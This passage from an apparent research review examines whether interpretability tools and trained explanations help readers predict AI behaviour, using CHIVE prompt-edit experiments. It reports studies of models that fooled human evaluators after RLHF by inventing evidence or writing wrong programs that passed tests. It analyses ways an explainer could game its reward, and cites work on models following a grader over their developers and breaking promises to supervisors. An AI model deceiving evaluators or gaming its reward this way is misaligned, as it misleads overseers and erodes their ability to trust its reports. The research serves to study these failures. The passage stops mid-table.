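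The 16-concept limit is meant to keep the explanation short enough for people to inspect, but it can discard useful information. For one type of disguised request, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The remaining concepts can also be hard for people to use. When Llama assumed that a user was male, one active concept had a label about the name "Jeff" and another had one about "Luis". The decoder had learned to use such signals, but a person would have to guess that the names mattered only because they are men's names.

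The labels can also be inconclusive. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, an active concept had a label that included legal contexts, which Huang and colleagues treat as supporting evidence. But the label also includes full stops, so the concept may have been responding to punctuation.

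Training on prediction did not make the concepts easier to understand than those of ordinary sparse autoencoders. With more training data, sparse autoencoders that allowed 50 active concepts overtook the new method on an automated interpretability score. Huang and colleagues call their decoder a "very rough" proxy for a human and did not test whether people could use the concepts to predict Llama's behavior.

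### Trained explanations tested on people

Rewards only indirectly related to prediction seem to improve it only slightly. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) trained models to make their explanations more consistent with their answers. This improved consistency by 43% to 292%, but raised a score based on simulatability by only 1.5% to 9.7%.

*Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a more direct approach called OPeX, a language model with 8 billion parameters that explains other models' behaviour. This makes it closer to an interpretability agent than to a model that explains itself. OPeX is trained by reinforcement learning on two scores. *Recoverability* measures how well an explanation helps reproduce the target model's outputs on examples that OPeX has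 seen, and *simulatability* measures how well it helps predict outputs on new ones.

Recoverability alone would be a poor reward, because an explanation that listed every example and its output would score perfectly without helping anyone predict the model's output on a new example. OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability. It outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4o, and explanations written by people. The gap between the two scores suggests that some explanations fit the examples better than they describe the target model's general behaviour.

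Malladi and Srivastava also report that OPeX's explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over "competent baselines" and helped them anticipate the target model's predictions. This is the most direct evidence so far that training an explainer on predictive success can help human readers. The baselines were other explanations, so the 15% does not measure the gain in simulatability over having no explanation. It is also unclear whether the 15% is a relative improvement or a gain in percentage points. From a starting accuracy of 60%, the first would bring accuracy to 69% and the second to 75%.

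*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started from data on how people respond to explanations. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements about whether a short text was by a person or an AI system. For each judgement, they had hints from a leading language model that suggested features to look for but did not give a verdict. Volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

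The researchers used these judgements to train a set of small networks to predict how people would respond to a given text and its hints. On new texts, the networks predicted 71% of individual judgements correctly. Always predicting the most common response to each item would have been correct only about 73% of the time, because people who saw the same text and hints often disagreed.

The networks then served as the simulated reader in training a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. If q is the predicted probability that a person will judge the text correctly, the reward is:

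reward = 1 + log q, but never less than −5

A hint earns about 0.9 if it gives people a 90% chance of being right, about 0.3 if it gives them an even chance, and −1.3 if it gives them only a 10% chance. Hints that are likely to mislead most people therefore lose more under this formula than they would if the reward were equal to q, the chance of being right. Separate penalties discouraged long hints and large departures from the original model's style.

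In a randomised experiment with people, the trained hints led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7%. This was 8% to 12% better than the alternatives, which included training on another model's preferences and training on the explainer's own accuracy at the task. The improvement therefore carried over from the simulated reader to real ones. None of the experiments that used off-the-shelf language models as readers had tested this.

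However, these volunteers were judging who wrote a text, not predicting a model. The explainer saw the same text, and language models are good at this task, so it could have worked out the answer and chosen hints that led people to it. People could then improve without learning anything they could apply to another text. An interpretability agent that had to write its explanation before seeing the test inputs could not give such hints, so its readers might improve less.

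## The CHIVE experiments on interpretability tools and trained self-explanations

Counterfactual Simulation Training worked well when researchers had planted a cue in the prompt, but much less well on general questions. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted and whose causes nobody knew in advance. In CHIVE, an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find out what causes it. The team used the results to test interpretability tools, and then to train models to explain themselves.

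### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns:

floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma usually said that the function returns 2 to 9.

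CHIVE investigates such a mistake in four steps:

1. Sample. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it. Here the question was whether a response gave the wrong range, and 26 of the 30 did.
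3. Investigate. An agent built on Opus edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments. When it renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.
4. Verify. Opus then judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

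The investigator, an interpretability agent that works from behaviour alone, concluded that parameter names suggesting a range lead Gemma to misstate the parameter's range.

A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Opus fees, not counting the cost of running the target model. The more thorough version, used for test data, cost about $1.90, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for five separate verification scores. A cheaper version for training data, with 10 responses per measurement and one verification score, cost about $0.90. At that price, 28,330 investigations cost about $26,000.

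### True and false claims

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, not the agent's explanations, because many of the explanations probably leave out a cause or get one partly wrong. They take up to four *claims* from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out edits with results in between.

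The table applies these rules to some of the randomNum experiments.

| Edit | Responses with the error | Change | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 points | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | −43 points | Left out |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 points | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | −13 points | False |
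| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 points | False |

The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation for an effect of the edit. Even if an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, two sets of 30 responses will typically differ by about 13 points, but hardly ever by 50.

The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent thought each of those edits was worth trying. A model that hadn't seen the result wrote the description of each edit, so that the wording wouldn't give away the answer. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that did not hold up when repeated. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

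### Three tools, no improvement

In the tool test, a simulated reader saw the conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also query one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the target model's activity at one point in the text, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct that activity.
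- A sparse autoencoder lists the labels of the most active features at a chosen point.

The table shows the results for Gemma with three different readers. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the reader gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| The reader sees | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
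| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the readers, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target model. Varying the number of queries, or the number of positions each query covered, changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better instructions and settings for each tool, but it found none.

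The tools also did not help with a version of Qwen3-8B that reasoned before answering, even though its reasoning could be misleading. For example, when asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

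Small samples are less likely to explain the result here than in many of the human studies. A comparison of two readers on a similar number of claims had a margin of error of about 0.02, so the test could have missed a slight benefit but probably not a large one.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools did change the readers' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus reversed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these reversals were towards "no effect". Opus's accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

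Karvonen and colleagues say the main problem is that the tools describe what is in the prompt and what the model is doing, but not how the two are connected. They had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for any direct statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the reader could work out from the conversation.

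In one case, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped Gemma from looking up xqc. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning lists of famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because the streamer is famous, and lowered its probability that changing the setting would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

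In another case, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The edit added that the chatbot must "respond to user questions in natural language". None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so Opus correctly inferred that the edit would have no effect. However, the tool shifted most of the answers it changed toward predicting no effect, so some of its successes may have been luck.

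The same kinds of tool had helped agents find behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planted behaviour tends to leave traces of something absent from the prompt. Anthropic, for example, used an activation oracle to recover the secret word from a model trained to play the guessing game Taboo. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such traces even when finetuned models were given unrelated web pages. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually visible in the prompt.

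It is unclear whether better tools could find the missing connection. The connection may be present in the model's activity but missing from the tools' output, or it may be recoverable only from the model's weights. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the tool access to more of the model's activity and rewarded it for accurate statements about the text. Most test scores improved, but not the score on whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activity may contain little information about what it would have done with a different prompt.

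Another defence of these tools is that they are meant to suggest causes, which researchers can then check in other ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Claude that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The researchers used the tool's descriptions to find faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. If agents can already think of the likely causes, they most need help choosing between them.

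### What the tool test leaves open

The readers could inspect the target model's activity but not change it. A reader that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and changing the model's internal activity would come close to that. The test therefore excluded activation patching and other methods that intervene on the model. An interpretability agent could use these methods before writing its explanation, so the null result applies only to three ways of reading a model's activity, not to interpretability agents in general.

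Anyone who can run the target model can also run the edit, so predicting these results has no practical value. Karvonen and colleagues see the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Having answers that are easy to check is an advantage for a reward. The explanations would be valuable if they also helped people in cases nobody had checked. For example, someone who knows why Gemma misread randomNum could watch for the same mistake in other code.

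The behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools might do better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more clearly. But they don't find the failures on simple cases encouraging, and they advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive evidence. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers called the test fair and said the result counts against the tools. The researcher also argued that the case for using them is strongest where prompt edits are impractical, for example because nobody can write a realistic enough test.

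### Training models to predict the effect of edits

Karvonen and colleagues next trained two target models, each on about 37,000 to 40,000 claims about its own behaviour. Each model saw one of its own conversations, followed by a claim, and learned to answer yes or no. Opus had investigated the smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, had investigated itself, so it could not simply be learning from a stronger model.

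Both models improved substantially on new claims, including claims from simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of what Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same conversations.

The training also generalised to planted cues, which the training data had not targeted. In one test, users described a dispute and gave their own opinion about who was at fault, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change if the opinion were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of cases where it had not. The larger model got better at ranking the cases but still rarely predicted a change, doing so for only 11% of the verdicts that the opinion had changed.

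The models did not seem to use any special knowledge of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true in reverse. This is encouraging for interpretability agents, because it suggests that an outside model can learn as much from a target's behaviour as the target can.

A later experiment found the opposite. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour, then tested whether it could detect its own lies, flattery and cheating. Qwen averaged an AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647. The tasks and models differed, so it is hard to say why the results conflict.

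That experiment also based a reward on CHIVE-style edits. The model stated how likely a behaviour was after an edit, and lost reward equal to the squared difference between its prediction and the measured rate. If the behaviour occurred 80% of the time, the model would lose 0.01 for predicting 70% and 0.25 for predicting 30%. The model was rewarded for predicting correctly rather than for writing explanations that helped someone else predict. Together with multiple-choice questions about the model's future responses, this training raised its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering, but its best score, 0.907, came when it answered without reasoning.

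### Learning to write explanations

A yes/no answer helps only someone who already has a particular edit in mind, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in investigation reports. Each report lists the causes, the edits that supported each one, and the causes that the experiments ruled out.

When asked why it had given an answer, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of cases where the opinion had affected the answer and 82% of cases where it had not. It had learned to mention the opinion without being able to tell whether the opinion was responsible. The larger model did better. Its accuracy at saying whether a planted cue was responsible rose from 59% to 68% across both kinds of cue, compared with 64% for Opus.

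The researchers then gave the explanations to five simulated readers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, and asked them to judge new claims. Explanations from the untrained models helped none of the readers. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped both weak and strong readers, but their target models made predictions from short records rather than behaving oddly in real conversations.

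Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to confident, specific, and often wrong statements about edits. The format of the training data probably encouraged such statements. The original reports described experiments that the investigator had run, but the trained model had to write its report without running experiments, so any results it gave were guesses presented as findings.

This training shows that a reward for improving readers' predictions could depend heavily on who reads the explanations. It did not test how such a reward would change the explanations, because it rewarded models for imitating reports.

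### Why the choice of reader matters

Suppose an explanation implies the right answer to 65% of the claims, and readers always follow it. A reader who would have scored 55% without it gains 10 points, and one who would have scored 75% loses 10. A reward based on the change in a reader's score would therefore reinforce the explanation if measured with the first reader and discourage it if measured with the second.

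In the earlier experiments, weak readers mostly gained more than strong ones. If explanations can also help weak readers while hurting strong ones, an agent trained with a weak reader could learn to write explanations that mislead more capable people. Training with a strong reader would penalise those explanations but might give little reward for modest improvements that would help less capable people. One precaution would be to score each explanation with several readers of different ability and withhold the reward if it made any reader's predictions much worse.

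The choice of reader also mattered in *StudentSim* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train language models as chess tutors. When GPT-5.4 played the student whose moves determined the reward, the tutor was less accurate than one without this training and made more serious factual errors. When the reward came from a model trained to behave like real students, the tutor received the best ratings on all three measures. That reward also included two other scores, so the choice of student may not explain the whole difference.

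All the readers in the CHIVE experiments were AI systems, so it is unclear whether people would respond more like the weak readers or the strong ones. The experiments also did not test how much the investigator's own explanations, which were based on real edits, would help a reader. Researchers could use CHIVE's data to test both. For instance, people could read the investigator's account of the randomNum error and predict the results of edits that the account doesn't mention.

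## How a persuasive but uninformative explanation could earn the reward

The training experiments described so far used language models, formulas or small networks as readers, so they offer little evidence of what an explainer would learn if its reward came from people. The nearest experiment, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), trained language models on a proxy for human approval rather than on how well people could predict a model. The models became better at convincing people but hardly any better at the tasks.

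### Approval rose but correctness did not

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate them, and use its scores as the reward. Wen and colleagues used RLHF on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

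In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. There was too little human data to train a reward model for this, so a program earned the reward if it passed its two easiest tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. In the table, approval is the share of outputs that evaluators accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted.

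| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by about 24 points on reading and 18 on programming, while correctness barely changed. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

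Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one choice and then arguing for the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, even though those tests weren't used in training. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

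As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, their arguments stayed unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and many evaluators said they were unsure. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the misleading behaviour, since the training method was otherwise the same.

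### A dispute about the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The training program cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer had enough text to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. The model being trained could therefore rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so there was little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

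They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original drop in accuracy therefore seems to have depended on other details as well as the missing text.

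Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Some of the programming problems had also been cut short. In the version of their post on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect in the programming setting. In a reply included there, the original researchers stand by their claim. They argue that such cuts are common in practice, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real evaluators don't have time to check long articles.

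The criticism makes the experiment much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. But it still leaves the finding that matters most here, that people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from a model trained against a judge that could not check the facts. A reward based on predictions avoids this weakness because the score always depends on what the target model does.

### Why accuracy is harder to fake than approval

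Under an approval reward, readers say whether an explanation convinces them, and the agent earns more when more of them say yes. Persuasive writing therefore raises the reward whether or not the explanation is true. Under an accuracy reward, readers predict the target model's outputs, and their opinion of the explanation matters only if it changes their predictions. If the explanation persuades them of something false, they will usually predict wrongly and the agent will lose reward. GPT-5.2's defence of its choice in the car-crash dilemma might have won approval, but it misled all five readers and would have earned nothing under an accuracy reward.

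An explanation can also be empty, meaning that its content does not depend on how the target model behaves. The decision theory used by Guo and colleagues puts a ceiling on what such an explanation can achieve. If readers know nothing else about the items, the ceiling is the score from always giving the most common answer:

best uninformed score = share of items that have the most common answer

An empty explanation can change a reader's answer, but it cannot make that answer more likely to be right than the most common answer. A mixture of answers cannot score higher than the best answer in it. When readers can see the input, an empty explanation cannot raise their score above the best that anyone could get from the input alone.

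Real readers often score below this ceiling, and an empty explanation can then help them. Suppose that 70% of edits leave the target model's output unchanged. Readers can't tell which edits matter, and they predict "no change" three-quarters of the time:

accuracy = 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60%

The agent now attaches the same sentence to every item: "The answer rests on stable features of the input, so the model will answer as before." Readers who believe it always predict "no change", and they are right 70% of the time. The agent earns a 10-point gain for a sentence it could have written without running the model. Simulated readers made this kind of mistake in the study by Mayne and colleagues, where they expected too many changes until an explanation made the first answer seem well founded.

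On a balanced test, where half of the edits change the output, the same sentence earns nothing:

accuracy without the sentence = 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 50%

accuracy with the sentence = 1 × 0.50 = 50%

If readers could spot the edits that matter well enough to score 60% on the balanced test by themselves, believing the sentence would lower their score by 10 points. Balancing the test therefore means that an empty explanation that would have raised readers' scores leaves them unchanged or lowers them.

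Guo and colleagues point out that people's gain from an explanation can exceed the value of all the information in the task if they started below the best score possible without that information. They regard this as a sign of poor task design, since simply telling people the base rate could have improved their performance. An experimenter could tell every reader the base rate, but people don't always use base rates sensibly, so balancing the items is safer.

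The balance has to hold within every group of items that readers can recognise. Suppose edits that add the word "not" change the output 90% of the time, other edits change it 10% of the time, and the test contains equal numbers of both. The test is balanced overall, but a reader who expects a change only when "not" is added will score 90%. An agent could guess that rule from general knowledge of language models. To detect this, the experimenters could give some readers a sham explanation written for a different model. If it helps them as much as the real explanation helps other readers, the agent should get no credit for explaining this model.

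### Readers who become more trusting

If a model is usually right, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them trust the model more. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the study of fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. People followed the model's verdict 78.7% of the time when it came with real highlights, and 73.4% of the time when it came with randomly highlighted words. Even the random highlights made people follow the model significantly more often than the verdict alone did.

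The machine was right 87% of the time. If people had followed it on 78.7% of reviews chosen at random, their accuracy would have been:

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71%

Their actual accuracy with real highlights was 72.5%, so they could have achieved almost all of it by following the machine more often, even if they could hardly tell when it was wrong. In another condition, the researchers told people the machine was only about 50% accurate, which also made them follow it more than if they had heard nothing about its accuracy. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

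Language models react similarly. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image and asked them to judge whether an answer to a question about it was correct. The researchers changed only the explanations, which another language model had written to support each answer, whether or not it was correct. The table shows how often the judges rejected answers, on average.

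| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but their ability to tell them apart did not clearly change. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a plain justification would have lowered their accuracy by 1 point. If 80% of the answers had been right and the rejection rates had stayed the same, it would have raised their accuracy by 6 points, so an explainer rewarded on that second test would learn to justify every answer.

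A filter for manipulative language would not have helped. The persuasive explanations used 41 techniques, including threats and appeals to authority, and the techniques that other models rated as more rhetorical misled the judges no more than the rest. Plain explanations also increased people's reliance the most in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. Explanations seem to persuade when they support the particular answer. When Cai and colleagues used generic text instead, the judges were slightly less willing to accept answers, and they were much less willing when the explanation came from a different question.

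Persuasive explanations could mislead the judges even when they knew the right answer. On easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, the explanations made them reject wrong answers less often (77% of the time, down from 84%). Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the explanations on the main questions, but Luna was misled on a separate dataset.

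The judges in this study rated answers, so the results apply most directly to rewards that depend on a model's verdict about an explanation. They apply less to rewards that depend on whether a reader's predictions are correct. But if test items show readers the target model's first answer and most edits leave it unchanged, greater trust in that answer would again raise the score.

### Leaked answers

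An agent that knows the test inputs could put the target model's answers in its explanation. The obvious precaution is to make the agent submit its explanation before anyone chooses the test inputs, and to use the same explanation for many of them. The agent then can't know which answers to include.

The agent could still run the target model on thousands of likely inputs and include a table of the results. A word limit makes this impractical, but it also leaves less room for exceptions readers may need. Some leaks would fit within any reasonable limit, such as a phrase that reveals which hidden label means "surgeon". To account for these, experimenters could credit the agent only for what its explanation adds over one that only names the classes.

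### Explanations written for the test

Even if the agent never sees the test items, it may learn what they are usually like. Wen's programming model had no access to the evaluators' tests, but those tests resembled the simple ones it had trained on, and it learned to pass them. An interpretability agent could similarly learn to describe only the behaviour that its tests usually cover.

Pres and colleagues saw something close to this when training narrowed Llama's refusal rules to extreme harms. Llama still agreed to requests that its old rules prohibited, but its consistency score on some of them rose from 0 to 1, because the new rules no longer covered them.

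The remedy is to include items on both sides of the boundary, as Pres and colleagues did in a later evaluation. Another model read each rule and wrote some requests that Llama would be expected to refuse under that rule and some that it would be expected to accept. Llama refused 36% of the expected refusals written from the original rules and 92% of those written from the trained ones.

That test has its own weakness, because its items depend on the explanation. One of the trained rules prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and the test request based on it asked how to engineer a dangerous virus. Almost any chatbot would refuse this, so a rule that mentions only extreme cases leads to easy questions. Independent items would avoid the problem, especially if they came from several sources that changed during training. But if the items are too unusual, the reward will favour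 explanations of behaviour that people are unlikely to encounter.

### A weak comparison group

Competing explanations of the same behaviour are scored against the same baseline, so the agent can gain from a weak comparison group only if it chooses what to explain. Suppose its explanations always raise readers' accuracy to 75%. It would earn 25 points for a behaviour that unaided readers predict 50% of the time, and 5 points for one they predict 70% of the time. The agent would learn to look for behaviour that people find hard to guess. Some of this would be valuable, since developers often want to hear about surprising behaviour. But people may also predict badly because the question is confusing or because they don't know how often the output changes, and a single sentence that clarifies the question or states the frequency could then earn a large reward.

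Experimenters can avoid much of this by choosing the behaviours themselves and strengthening the comparison group. They could give that group the base rate, as many examples of the target model's outputs as the other readers see, and a sham explanation of similar length. The sham should come from a system that has not studied the target model. A very capable system may still guess a good deal about the target, which will shrink the measured gain. This is fair, because the agent should earn a reward only for what its experiments revealed, but small gains are harder to detect.

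### A target model that becomes easier to predict

If training can change the target model as well as the explanation, simplifying the model's behaviour may be the easiest way to improve predictions. Pres and colleagues note that a model which claims to refuse every request, and does so, is perfectly consistent. To prevent this, they penalised unnecessary refusals and kept training the model on ordinary instructions. Even so, training the responses made readers more accurate whether or not they had seen the rules. The researchers also warn that their method could discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

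An interpretability agent should therefore have no influence over the target model. The experimenters can keep the model fixed and record its outputs on the test inputs before the agent begins. They should also choose the model's settings and instructions, because an agent that controlled these could pick ones that make the model always give the same answer.

Using a fixed copy of the model solves the problem only during the agent's training. Developers will want to use the explanations to change the model. If they also earn credit for having a predictable model, they will again have an incentive to simplify its behaviour.

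### Claims that are wrong only in rare cases

Average accuracy treats every test item alike, so a confident rule can score well despite failing in the few cases that matter. Suppose that 1,000 test requests ask for dangerous instructions, and 20 of them present the request as part of a story. The target model complies with 8 of the 20 and refuses everything else. Compare two explanations:

- "The model never gives dangerous instructions." Readers predict a refusal every time and are right on 992 requests, or 99.2%.
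- "The model often complies when the request is part of a story." Readers predict compliance on all 20 stories and are right on 988 requests, or 98.8%.

The warning describes a serious fault, but it earns less than the false reassurance. Asking readers for probabilities would help. Suppose that on each story they lose the square of the difference between their stated probability of compliance and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model complies and 0 if it doesn't. Readers who trust the reassurance and answer 0% lose 8 points on the 20 stories. Readers who see the warning and answer 40% lose 8 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16, or 4.8 points. The warning would then earn more than the reassurance, though the difference is tiny compared with the whole test.

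Experimenters can make the difference larger by including more of the rare cases or giving them more weight. Too much weight would encourage false alarms, so they would also need to include ordinary stories and harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. More fundamentally, somebody has to know which rare cases to include. Pres and colleagues expect that their method may miss rare behaviour, because it rewards explanations only for behaviour that appears during training. If an agent discovered a fault that no test item covers, it would earn no reward for mentioning it.

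### Mistakes of a simulated reader

Replacing people with a trained model adds another set of weaknesses for the agent to exploit. Some are specific to the model, such as a phrase that always makes it predict "no change", while others are shared with people. In Wen's programming experiment, the automatic reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Training against this reward still produced programs that misled people, because the reward and the evaluators both relied on simple tests.

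Telling a model judge to be more careful is an unreliable defence. Judges rejected more wrong answers on average when Cai and colleagues told them to be conservative, and also when they had to answer the question themselves before judging. But the conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 23 points for one judge and slightly lowered it for another, so each judge would need separate testing. Using several judges helps only if they have different weaknesses, but explanations made 12 of the 14 judges tested more accepting.

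A better safeguard is to have people make predictions from a sample of the newest explanations throughout training. If the simulated reader's gain keeps rising and people's gain does not, the agent has probably begun to exploit the simulated reader. Such checks are more trustworthy for predictions than for approval. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who inspect a few outputs can be misled too. But a person misled by an explanation of the target model will make a wrong prediction, and the experimenters will see the error when they compare it with the model's output. The sample may still miss an exploit that appears in only a few explanations.

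### How likely agents are to find these openings

An agent does not need to be very capable to exploit a weakness in the reward. The models that misled Wen's evaluators had only 7 billion parameters. More capable models may also reason about the *grader*, the process that scores their outputs, which would help them find weaknesses faster.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how far models act on what they believe the grader rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary behaviour, because a model that follows its developers' wishes and one that follows the grader act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing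 the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

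| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
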